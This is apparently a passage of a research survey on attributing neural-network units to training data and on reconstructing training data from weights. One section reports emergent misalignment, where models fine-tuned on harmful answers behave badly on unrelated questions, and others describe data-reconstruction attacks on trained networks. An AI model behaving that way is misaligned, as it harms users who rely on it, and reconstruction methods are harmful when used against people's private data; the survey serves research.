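Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, gave readable lists of examples as often as single neurons did. A readable list is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the unit for anything in particular. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

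Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the layout of BERT's activations. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences farthest out in any direction are therefore likely to be near each other and similar. But some patterns held more widely. For 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. About 6% of pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages.

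Their advice was to test every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may be less of a problem for neurons that promote a particular next token, and when the top texts come from a varied collection. Its top texts for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly only in one kind of text.

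### Mechanistic data attribution

Chen, Luo and Pan developed mechanistic data attribution (MDA) to find the examples that formed a unit. For an induction head, it works as follows:

1. *Choose a metric.* The researchers feed the model a random sequence of 8 to 20 tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measure how strongly the head attends to the token that followed it in the first. They track this score over closely spaced checkpoints and select the stretch of training in which it climbs from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5.
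2. *Isolate the unit's weights.* A head's query and key matrices determine where it looks, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. An induction head needs all four. In Pythia-14M, they hold about 16,000 of the model's 14 million weights.
3. *Write a probe function.* The probe f is a number that rises as the head does its job better and that has a gradient. Here it is the amount that the head's own output directly adds to the score of the correct next token in repeated random text. Random tokens keep memorised phrases from affecting the result.
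4. *Put the probe into the influence formula.* It replaces the loss on a test example, and the formula covers only the head's weights.
5. *Rank the examples.* The researchers compute a score for every training example in the selected stretch.
6. *Retrain.* They change the training data according to the ranking and check whether the head develops differently.

The score in step 5 is

score = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ g

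where g is the gradient of the example's loss and H is the EK-FAC estimate of the curvature, both for the head's weights alone. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the head. The calculation treats the query and key matrices as one block, because attention depends on the two together, and adds separate scores for the value and output matrices.

Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Their probe is the average attention to that token in random text, and the formula covers only their query and key matrices. For a neuron, Chen and colleagues propose using its activation on suitable texts as the probe and applying the formula to its incoming and outgoing weights. Their retraining experiments cover only the two kinds of attention head.

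### Deleting and duplicating the top examples

The experiments used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. Scoring the whole training set would have taken too much computation, so Chen and colleagues scored every example in a window of 700 to 1,200 steps in which the head forms. This window is less than 1% of Pythia's 143,000 steps and contains about 700,000 to 1.2 million examples. They then repeated the training with the same settings and data order, but either set the gradients of the top-scoring examples to zero or inserted extra copies of them. The top-scoring examples were at most about an eighth of those in the window.

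Deleting the examples slowed the heads' formation or weakened them, as the first section described. Duplicating the examples made the heads form earlier, while random insertions of the same size had little effect. These results held for both induction heads and previous-token heads.

The top examples for induction heads were full of repetition, so a simple search for repeated phrases might have worked equally well. Chen and colleagues tested this with a control set matched for repeated two- and three-token phrases, source and variety of tokens. The examples chosen by MDA strengthened the head more than the control set did. They also did better than examples chosen with a probe that measured only where the head attends. Training a head to attend to the right place apparently takes somewhat different text from training it to copy what is there.

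MDA found examples for a behaviour that several heads share, rather than for one specific head. In Pythia-14M, the lists of top examples for three induction heads overlapped heavily with one another and much less with the lists for three other heads. The top examples for one induction head scored roughly ten times higher on induction heads than on most others, and deleting or duplicating them also changed the other induction heads.

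In the 160-million-weight model, changing the data weakened some heads and strengthened others. One head's induction score fell by 0.26. In the smallest model, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1, and most scores moved in the same direction. A researcher who traces only one head in a larger model can therefore wrongly conclude that the model failed to learn something when another head learned it instead.

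Chen and colleagues also used the deletions and duplications to study in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the average loss over the first 50. In-context learning weakened and strengthened along with the induction heads. They accept that something else may have caused both changes. Text with long repeats could plausibly teach a model to use its context in other ways.

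### Synthetic examples

If repetition helps because of its structure, artificial text with the same structure should help too. Chen and colleagues gave the 2,000 top examples from the smallest model to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate new text from them. The team inserted between 10,000 and 100,000 generated examples into each training run.

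| Model | Source of the patterns | Induction score without added text | Induction score with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| Pythia-70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| Pythia-160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 |

The scores rose by between 10% and 16% with patterns from the smallest model, and by less than 3% with patterns from the 160M model itself. It may therefore be possible to find useful data patterns with a small model and apply them to a larger one. However, the table compares adding the synthetic text with adding nothing, not with adding the same amount of random text.

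In the smallest model, synthetic examples worked better than real top examples when up to 50,000 were used. At 100,000, real examples worked better, probably because the generated text had become too uniform.

### Many examples, one gradual effect

Many examples seem to contribute to the formation of an induction head. Among the examples with positive scores, the top 10% account for up to half of the total. But the models with deleted and duplicated examples eventually reach similar scores, so the other 90% are evidently enough to form the head.

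The influential examples are also spread evenly through the window, even though the head forms abruptly. Chen and colleagues replaced the most influential examples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with those from earlier and later steps. All of these replacements worked better than random ones, so the head does not depend on a particular batch at a particular step. They conclude that the effects of many examples accumulate steadily during training until the head forms.

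A more drastic test set the gradients of a random 95% of the examples in the window to zero, and the induction score still rose, so no particular example can be essential. But the remaining 5% still had the usual proportion of repetitive texts, and Adam's scaling of the steps would have made up for much of the lost gradient. The test therefore shows only that an induction head can form without most of the repetitive text, not that it can form without any.

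An earlier experiment on images had a similar result. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then trained probes to detect two concepts, snakes and boundaries between fine and coarse patterns. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations of one layer as input. They used TRAK to rank the training images by their effect on each probe's output.

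In an early layer, the top images for the snake concept showed snake-like textures, and in deeper layers they showed whole snakes. Yet retraining without the top 10,000 images did not change how well a probe could detect either the snake concept or the boundary concept. Konz and colleagues conclude that learning a concept depends on many examples, each contributing a little. The attribution scores were fairly even across the images, so the top-ranked images may not have differed much from the rest. The test for the boundary concept was also coarse, with only 20 images.

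For both heads and image concepts, a ranked list of examples is best read as a sample of the training data that helps produce them. The list can suggest that a pattern matters, such as long repeats, and researchers can test this by changing how often the pattern occurs in the training data.

### Effects through earlier layers

MDA also misses some indirect ways that data can form a head, because its formula covers only the head's own weights. For example, an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In a text of the form A B … A, the previous-token head marks B as following A. At the second A, the induction head finds that mark and copies B. A text that improves the previous-token head therefore helps the induction head, even if it hardly changes the induction head's own weights.

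Chen and colleagues decided against adding up the influence along the whole path because the total would not separate the effects of the previous-token head from those of the induction head. Their scores therefore estimate direct influence on a unit, and a complete history of the induction head would also have to cover the heads it relies on.

For larger models, they ranked the training examples but did not retrain the models. Tracing took 80 GPU-hours for OLMo-2-1B and 384 for OLMo-2-7B, compared with 11.6 for Pythia-14M. The top examples for induction heads in the OLMo models included alphabetical word lists, tables of months and figures, and lists of near-identical search phrases. These examples repeat a format more than an exact string of tokens. This fits the smaller models' results, but the evidence comes only from reading the top examples, and no one has checked whether deleting them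 would delay the heads' formation.

The results for SAE features also rely on inspecting the returned examples. For one feature in Pythia-70M, MDA returned mathematical formulas in LaTeX, and for another it returned text with many line breaks. The proposed set of weights is also questionable, because it consists of the SAE's own weights for the feature, which pretraining never changed. Pretraining examples formed the feature by changing the language model's weights in the layer the SAE is trained on and the layers below it.

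### Influence on a direction

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, avoid this problem by differentiating with respect to the model's own trained weights. They choose a direction v in one layer's activations, which can be an SAE feature or the direction of a trait such as "evil". The measured quantity is

φ = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the layer's activation on a test text x. The rest is the usual influence formula. The gradient of φ passes through every trained weight that affects the activation, including those in earlier layers, so the score includes effects that MDA leaves out.

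Kowal and colleagues also derive simpler scores from this one. If we ignore the curvature and how the weights link the training example to the test text, the score becomes v · ∂L/∂a, the slope of the training example's loss along the chosen direction. Two further simplifications need no gradients. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples.

| Method | What it compares | Seconds |
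|---|---|---|
| Influence function | The example's gradient with that of a test loss | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | The example's gradient with that of v · a(x) | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer, along v | 142 |
| Vector filter | Activations on the training answer alone, along v | 57 |

The times for the first two methods do not include estimating the curvature. The vector filter is similar to the low-compute procedure at the start of this section, since it ranks training texts by how strongly they activate a direction. It therefore gives a high score to an answer the model would already produce, even though training on that answer would change the model little.

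To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mixtures of half normal and half harmful answers. The harmful answers contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mathematical mistakes or objectionable opinions. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers removed the top-ranked examples, retrained the models and had a language model score their answers for traits such as "evil".

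Concept Influence gave better results than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The vector filter did well when the training data resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes. But on a set of real conversations, the vector filter did best. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on the full dataset, and an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of 2.3 on a scale of 100.

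These experiments test whether the examples change the model's output. They don't test how the "evil" direction formed, because it already existed in the model before fine-tuning. The top examples pushed the model further along it. Finding the texts that created the direction would require applying the method to pretraining, where there are far more examples and the direction itself changes.

### How a head responds to a shift in the data

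One can also estimate how a unit would respond to a slight shift in the whole data mixture, for instance towards computer code, rather than score individual examples by their effect on the unit. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this response a susceptibility. They estimate it without retraining, by making small random changes to the trained model's weights.

To study one head, they hold all other weights fixed and let the head's weights wander. A sampling program adds random noise while also following the gradient and pulling the weights back towards their trained values, so it mostly visits nearby settings with a low loss. At each setting, the researchers record φ, the rise in the model's average loss L, and ℓ, the loss on one particular token in its context. The susceptibility for that token is

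χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together. Suppose the program visits two settings, one where φ is 0.2 and ℓ − L has risen by 0.5, and another where φ is 0 and ℓ − L hasn't changed. The covariance is 0.025, so χ is −0.025. Damaging the head makes this token harder to predict, so the head seems to help predict it. If ℓ − L had fallen by 0.5 instead, χ would be +0.025, and the head would seem to make the token harder to predict. In practice, Baker and colleagues first subtract each head's average, so the sign of a token's χ is relative to other tokens.

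Averaging χ over a new dataset's tokens gives the head's response to a shift towards that dataset. If φ is the loss on a test example instead of a quantity tied to a head, the same formula gives a version of the influence function.

They tested the method on a transformer with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. For each layer, they made a table of susceptibilities with a row for each token and a column for each head, and looked for the combinations of heads that accounted for most of the variation. The strongest combination accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, and involved all the heads about equally. It separated tokens that begin a word from those that end one.

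The second combination separated the induction circuit from the other heads, with positive values for the two induction heads and the three first-layer heads they rely on, and negative values for the rest. In the data, it contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. The same split appeared in four separately trained models, but this combination explained only 1.8% of the variation in one layer and 0.4% in the other. The researchers could recognise it because earlier experiments had identified the circuit. Someone studying an unfamiliar model would find it harder to decide which small combinations are meaningful.

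*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the method to Pythia-14M. It groups 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities and finds hundreds of patterns, including sentence openings, mathematical notation and code-like syntax. This links the heads to kinds of data that no one had to choose in advance.

A susceptibility describes the finished model, so it can help identify which regularities a head reflects, but not which updates built it. The estimates also depend on the sampling program, and Baker and colleagues say the effect of its settings is poorly understood. Each head needs its own set of samples, which adds to the computation required for large models.

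### Following features through training

MDA starts by finding when a unit forms. This is easy for a head, because it occupies the same place at every checkpoint. It is harder for a feature, which has to be matched from one checkpoint to the next, because SAEs trained separately may divide the activations differently.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns from many checkpoints together. It has one list of feature activations z for each text and a separate set of directions for each checkpoint t:

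activations at t ≈ z₁d₁(t) + z₂d₂(t) + …

The length of dᵢ(t) indicates how strongly feature i is present at that checkpoint. A penalty in the crosscoder's training keeps dᵢ(t) short when the feature does not exist yet.

They applied this to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the random starting weights and faded later. Most others began to form around step 1,000, when feature directions also changed sharply. More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was only 0.31.

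In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads. But the induction head that Chen and colleagues traced in Pythia-160M formed within the first 800 steps. The models differ in size, and a feature may cover only some of the cases a head handles. A search for the data behind a feature would therefore need a range of training steps chosen for that feature, since the range for a related head could miss the period when the feature formed.

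*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints of Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Features that detected particular tokens gave way to features for grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued even after the model's test performance had stopped improving. So the texts that first produced a feature may differ from those that gave it its final meaning.

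Some features may come partly from a model's random starting weights rather than its training data. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matched features that were active on the same tokens. They found about 50 long-lasting features in each model. By step 1,000, 73% of these features were present in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one. About a third were already weakly active before the first update, so training had strengthened an existing response.

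The long-lasting features also contributed more to the model's performance. In the smaller model, removing all 51 of them raised the loss by 0.90, while removing 49 similarly broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57, though the uncertainty ranges of these two figures overlap. The gap was clearer in the larger model, where the loss rose by 0.52 and 0.14 respectively.

Each SAE learned from only about 256,000 activations. Ghosh and colleagues found that few features of this type of SAE recur even when it is trained on 5 million tokens. Many of the features that seem to appear or vanish between checkpoints may therefore reflect the SAEs rather than the model. This is less likely for the long-lasting features, since they had to match across several checkpoints.

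A feature's triggers and its effects can also settle at different times. The long-lasting features responded to much the same tokens at step 1,000 as at the end of training, but their directions continued to change. When Stecher and colleagues replaced these features' directions in the finished smaller model with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features. Text from early in training may therefore have determined when a feature is active, while text from much later may have determined how the rest of the network could use it.

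*Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies the weight matrix that converts a model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. A sparse dictionary, which rebuilds each token's weights from a few shared directions, explained 81% of the variation across checkpoints in Pythia-6.9B and 85% in OLMo-2-7B. In the Pythia models, the matrix's main directions moved most between steps 128 and 512, early in training.

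That is before most of the features found by Ge and colleagues begin to form, although the loss is already falling quickly. They found that during this phase the models mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. By the end of it, the loss was close to the lowest value a model could reach with those statistics alone.

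## Formulas linking finished weights to the data

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the weights of a simplified transformer early in training. The formulas express each weight matrix directly in terms of word counts, so there is no need to record and add up the updates.

### Word counts in the first steps

The model has attention layers but no MLP layers. Each word in the vocabulary has its own input, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise (one-hot tokens). The output matrix therefore has one weight for every ordered pair of words, such as the weight from "the" to "cat". The weights start at or near zero, and each step of plain gradient descent uses the whole dataset.

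With all weights at zero, the model gives each of the N words in the vocabulary a probability of 1/N. When "cat" follows "the", the update raises the weight from "the" to "cat" in proportion to the error, 1 − 1/N. When another word follows "the", the update lowers this weight in proportion to 1/N. Averaged over the text, one step with learning rate η adds η times

B(the, cat) = P(the) × P(cat | the) − P(the)/N

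where P(the) is the share of tokens that are "the" and P(cat | the) is the share of those that "cat" follows. As long as the predictions stay close to uniform, every step adds nearly the same amount, so after s steps the weight is about sηB.

The text "the cat sat the cat ran the dog sat the cat" has ten pairs of neighbouring words and five different words. "The" starts four of the pairs, and "cat" follows in three of them, so B(the, cat) = 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.4/5 = 0.22. After 10 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, the weight is about 0.022.

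| Pair | Share of pairs that start with the first word | How often the second word follows it | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, cat | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| the, dog | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| the, sat | 0.4 | 0 | −0.08 |
| dog, sat | 0.1 | 1 | 0.08 |

The weight from "dog" to "sat" is only about a third of the weight from "the" to "cat", even though "sat" always follows "dog", because "dog" is rarer. This changes with longer training. If the model had only its output matrix, its predictions would approach the true share of each next word in the data, and the weights from "the" to "cat" and "dog" would differ by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, however common "the" is.

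The formula for the value matrices, which determine what attention copies, also needs a table of context, Φ. For each word, Φ holds the average share of the preceding text that every other word makes up, compared with what is usual. In a collection of children's stories, the words with high values for "fish" include "pond", "lake" and "boat". After s steps, each value matrix is approximately

½ s(s − 1) η² ΦᵀBᵀ

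The weight from "pond" to "little" is large if words that tend to appear after "pond", such as "fish", often come directly after "little". This weight is a sum over the whole vocabulary, so no single pair of words explains it. The attention matrices, which determine what the model attends to, combine B and Φ in a longer product that reflects how well one word helps predict what comes after another.

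These matrices grow at very different rates. The factor in front of the statistics is sη for the output matrix, about (sη)²/2 for the value matrices and about (sη)⁴/8 for the attention matrices. When sη is 0.1, these factors are 0.1, 0.005 and 0.0000125.

### How long the formulas hold

Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer model of this kind, using the 3,000 most common words of TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. They compared the predicted and learned matrices by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the matrices differ only by a positive scale factor. With a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 in 100 passes through the data. With a rate of 0.05, it was at least 0.9 for every matrix after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

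The formulas therefore approximate the weights for much longer than the theorem guarantees. For three layers and texts of 200 tokens, its conditions cover only about five steps at the lower learning rate. But the model was still far from fully trained. At the higher rate, its loss fell from 8.00, the value for guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35. The squared cosine similarity is the share of a matrix's total squared weight that the formula can account for, so a similarity of 0.7 leaves about half unexplained. Individual weights may fit the formula better or worse than the matrix as a whole.

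An ordinary language model has no separate weight for each pair of words, because it represents each of its tens of thousands of tokens as a list of a few thousand numbers. For Pythia-1.4B, Im and colleagues therefore passed each token through the model alone, computed how similarly each layer treats every pair of tokens, and compared these similarities with those given by their formulas. This comparison doesn't depend on the positions of weights, which are arbitrary, but it doesn't test a formula for any particular weight.

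Early in training, the model agreed strongly with the formulas in every layer, except in the first layer's attention. It then drifted away from them, starting with the earlier layers. Among the three layers whose heads were examined separately, the heads in the middle layer diverged from one another soonest. Word statistics explain much of the model's early structure, but later training adds structure that these formulas don't include.

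### A network with an exact solution

For some networks, a formula links the weights to the data throughout training. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli found one in 2013 for deep linear networks. These networks have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them, so their weight matrices multiply into a single matrix.

Suppose a two-layer linear network learns that sparrows move and fly and that trout move and swim. Each animal has its own input and each property has its own output. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits the table of animals and their properties into two patterns.

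| Fact | What the animals share | How they differ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrows move | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trout move | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sparrows fly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Trout fly | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Sparrows swim | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Trout swim | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The shared pattern has a strength σ of 1.73, and the difference has a strength of 1. If training starts from small weights, the amount u of each pattern in the network grows at a rate proportional to u(σ − u). It rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off at σ. The network learns the stronger pattern first, in roughly 60% of the time the other takes. The combined weight from "trout" to "flies" therefore rises towards 0.5 and later returns to 0. As in the three-topic layer, a final weight of 0 can be the sum of patterns that cancel.

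The network is solvable because, without nonlinear functions, the loss depends on the data only through averages of how the inputs vary together and how they vary with the outputs. In this example, the animals also have separate inputs and appear equally often, so the two patterns don't interfere. With ReLU nodes between the layers, each example would activate its own set of nodes, and the averages would no longer be enough to determine the loss. Even in the linear case, the data determines only the product of the two matrices, and how that product divides into individual weights depends on the starting values.

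### One term for each example

Another kind of formula applies at the end of training. In 2023, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, derived one for networks trained with weight decay. At a minimum of the total loss, the pull of weight decay towards zero exactly balances the pull of the training examples, so

θ = −(1/λ) Σ ℓ′ᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here θ is the list of finished weights, λ is the strength of weight decay, and Φ is the network's output. The slope ℓ′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss on example i changes with that output. Each weight is a sum with one term per example, and each term is the example's remaining error multiplied by the weight's effect on the output. The formula uses only the finished network and the data.

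The one-weight spam filter was trained on 800 spam and 200 ordinary e-mails. If weight decay lowers its weight from 0.8 to 0.64, each spam e-mail has a term of 0.00144 and each ordinary one has a term of −0.00256, which gives 1.152 − 0.512 = 0.64. With much weaker decay, the weight is 0.792. The spam terms then total 16.6 and the ordinary terms −15.8, so they largely cancel, as terms do in a record of updates. The terms in the formula also differ from counterfactual effects. With the stronger decay, leaving out one spam e-mail would lower the weight by only about 0.0003, a fifth of its term.

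A related formula covers some classifiers trained without weight decay. Suppose a network sorts images into two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the sign of its output is its answer. Once it classifies every training image correctly, larger weights always lower the loss further, so the weights keep growing while their direction settles. Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, use a theorem about this direction. For a suitable overall scale of the weights,

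θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Each training example now has its own number λᵢ, which is never negative and is zero unless the example is on the margin, meaning that its yΦ is the smallest in the training set. The network classifies these examples least confidently. The loss on the others shrinks exponentially faster, so late updates come almost entirely from the examples on the margin.

For example, a classifier with two weights might be trained on A = (1, 0) and C = (3, 1) from the positive class and B = (0, 1) from the negative class. The weights settle in the direction (1, −1), which gives outputs of 1 for A, 2 for C and −1 for B. A and B are on the margin, and the direction equals A − B. C may have caused large updates early in training, but it has no term in the formula, and training without it would lead to the same direction.

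The theorem applies only to networks where multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Many ReLU networks meet this condition, but transformers don't, because each layer adds its result to its input.

### Recovering images from weights

Haim and colleagues ran the margin formula backwards, treating the weights as known and the training images as unknown:

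1. They started with twice as many random images as the training set contained, assigned half to each class, and gave each a random λ.
2. They computed the formula's right-hand side for these images and measured how far it was from the actual weights.
3. They adjusted the images and the λ values by gradient descent to reduce this gap, with penalties for negative λ values and for impossible pixel values.

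The networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 nodes each. One was trained to tell animals from vehicles on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and another to tell odd from even digits on 500 MNIST images. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million weights, each of which gives an equation, and its training images contain about 1.5 million unknown pixel values.

The method recovered dozens of recognisable, slightly noisy training images. The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the formula implies. But of the 1,000 nodes in the first layer, at most three or four had incoming weights that resembled a training image. An image can therefore be recoverable from all the weights together even if no single node's weights resemble it.

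The researchers identified the best reconstructions by comparing them with the real training images. An outsider without those images could not use this method to separate good reconstructions from the many candidates that are only noise. The networks were also unusually favourable for reconstruction, because they had trained for a million passes from very small starting weights in the first layer.

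Buzaglo and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions. With weight decay, the method worked on networks with ordinary starting weights, on a small convolutional network (a common type for images) and with other loss functions. From networks trained on 500 images, they obtained 40 good reconstructions when the images had two classes and 101 when they had ten, probably because more images lie on a margin when there are more classes. They also recovered some images, at lower quality, from a network with 10,000 nodes per hidden layer trained on 5,000 images.

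More nodes generally improve reconstruction. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) also reports better results from wider networks, using 100 data points. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), such reconstruction methods had worked only with simple models and at most a few thousand examples. *ImpMIA* applies the margin formula to the easier task of picking likely training examples from a pool of candidates.

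### Different data, the same weights

The formula can have many solutions even when it gives more equations than unknowns. In a two-layer ReLU network, it expresses a node's incoming weights as a weighted sum of the training images that activate the node. Two images of the same class that activate the same nodes could therefore be replaced by one blended image, which would satisfy the formula equally well. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that one can also split an image into two. If the training images leave some direction unused, such as a pixel that is always black, the alternative images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones.

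They tested this with 500 random points at a known distance from the origin. All the reconstructions satisfied the formula about equally well, but those that started at the wrong distance ended far from the real points. In another test, they added a constant to every pixel before training. With a small shift, the reconstructions kept only vague features of a few training images, and with a large one they failed completely. The successful reconstructions therefore relied on knowing the range of pixel values as well as the weights.

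What the weights reveal also depends on the function that each node applies to its sum. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, worked this out for two-layer networks:

- If the nodes pass on their sums unchanged, the formula determines only the weighted sum of the examples, Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ. In the classifier with two weights, A and B together leave the same direction as a single positive example at (1, −1).
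- If the nodes square their sums, it determines only a table of weighted products between pairs of inputs.
- If the nodes cube their sums or use a higher power, it can determine the individual margin examples.

The last result requires examples of equal length, none of which is a combination of the others. It also requires enough nodes, about 4.7 million for cubing nodes and CIFAR-10 pictures. ReLU nodes pass on positive sums unchanged, so they are closer to the linear case, and blended images can therefore satisfy the formula.

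### Stand-in data for language models

Small adjustments can reconstruct pixels but not text, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SELECT, a method that instead picks existing texts from a public collection. It needs a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, and it picks texts one at a time so that the sum of their gradient updates points from the old weights towards the new ones. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model supplies the labels. To save computation, SELECT uses only gradients from the last layer and compresses them.

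Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on 10,000 examples of each task, then picked 1,000 Wikipedia passages and trained new models on them. The table gives the accuracy of these models.

| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen by SELECT | Actual fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

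The chosen passages were much better training data than random ones but only slightly more similar to the original texts. On the news task, their distance from the original data was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages and about 0.69 for a set made up entirely of original examples. The change in the weights thus helped to find text with a similar training effect, which many different texts can have. Choosing the 1,000 passages with the best individual scores was worse than choosing at random because those passages were too much alike.

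Recovering the proportions of different kinds of data is more feasible. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) blends the weights from before and after fine-tuning in 15 ratios, as a substitute for the missing checkpoints. At each blend, it measures how well the gradients from each category of text agree with the direction of the final weights. A small network then converts these measurements into proportions, which it learns to do from other models fine-tuned on known mixtures.

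They tested this on four datasets, each with 3 to 10 categories, such as news topics. The average error was 4.6 percentage points per category for the language model BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. The method requires samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, so it can't discover a category the investigator hasn't thought of.

A language model can also inspect the weights of another network and guess what data produced them. Takehi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks, including language models trained on English, Python code or Japanese in Latin letters. GPT-6 Astra saw only the middle layers of these language models and named the right language in all six attempts. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiments with similar networks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which answered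 "English" in all 15 runs, even for the other two languages. But it correctly identified the attention heads that copy earlier text in every run. Claude could evidently work out what these heads do from their weights, while its answers about the data were a default guess. The two studies used different networks, so they don't show which model is better at inferring training data from weights.

### Where a memorised example is stored

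A training example changes a ReLU node's incoming weights only if it activates the node, so it leaves a trace in only some of the network's weights. *Mnemonist* (Shamsabadi, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) uses this to improve an attack by someone who knows every training example except one. The attacker trains many models, each with a different extra example, and trains another network to reconstruct the extra example from a model's weights. Mnemonist restricts this network to the most informative groups of weights, which reduced the reconstruction error by 12% to 20% in four runs. The gain is modest, and few real attackers would know so much about the data.

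Memorised text in language models is harder to locate. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reviews several attempts, which point to different parts of the network. One group found that memorised passages have larger gradients in the lower layers, and linked memorisation to a particular attention head there. Another reduced word-for-word recall by switching off attention in the highest layers, without harming the model's general performance. This shows that recall depends on those layers, but the passages may be stored elsewhere.

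A third study found that certain phrases early in a passage trigger the model to recall some of the later words, and that the model fills in the rest using its general knowledge of language. *Guess or Recall?* concludes that the traces of a memorised paragraph are spread over many triggers and mixed with weights that the model uses for other text, so the paragraph has no single location.

### How much the weights can hold

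The number of weights limits how much of the training data anyone could recover from them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and a full sequence carried 704. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. The researchers calculated how many bits the trained model would save them in storing the data, and added data until this saving stopped growing.

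The limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. At 3.6 bits, a model with 7 billion weights can hold about 3.2 gigabytes. Its training text might be 4 trillion tokens, or some 16 terabytes at four characters per token, about 5,000 times as much. Even compressed to 3 bits per token, the text would take up 1.5 terabytes. If the model's capacity were divided equally among documents of 1,000 tokens, each would get about 6 bits, less than one uncompressed character needs.

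Other experiments give different figures:

- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight for artificial facts.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per weight for an adapter, a small set of weights that fine-tuning adds to a model, and says the true capacity may be higher.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per weight when small transformers memorised random labels.

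The choice between these figures hardly affects the conclusion. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each take up 14 gigabytes, which is too little to hold the whole training set even if every bit stored text.

This rules out reconstructing the full pretraining data from the weights alone, but not recovering statistics, such as the shares of different kinds of text, or particular passages. A model doesn't divide its capacity equally and may store a frequently repeated text in full. Fine-tuning data can be small enough to fit completely. The 10,000 short texts that Morris, Yin and colleagues used for each task take up less than 3 megabytes, while GPT-2 Medium could hold about 160 megabytes at 3.6 bits per weight. The limit doesn't apply to methods that rank known examples, because someone who already has the training data only needs to find the relevant documents in it.

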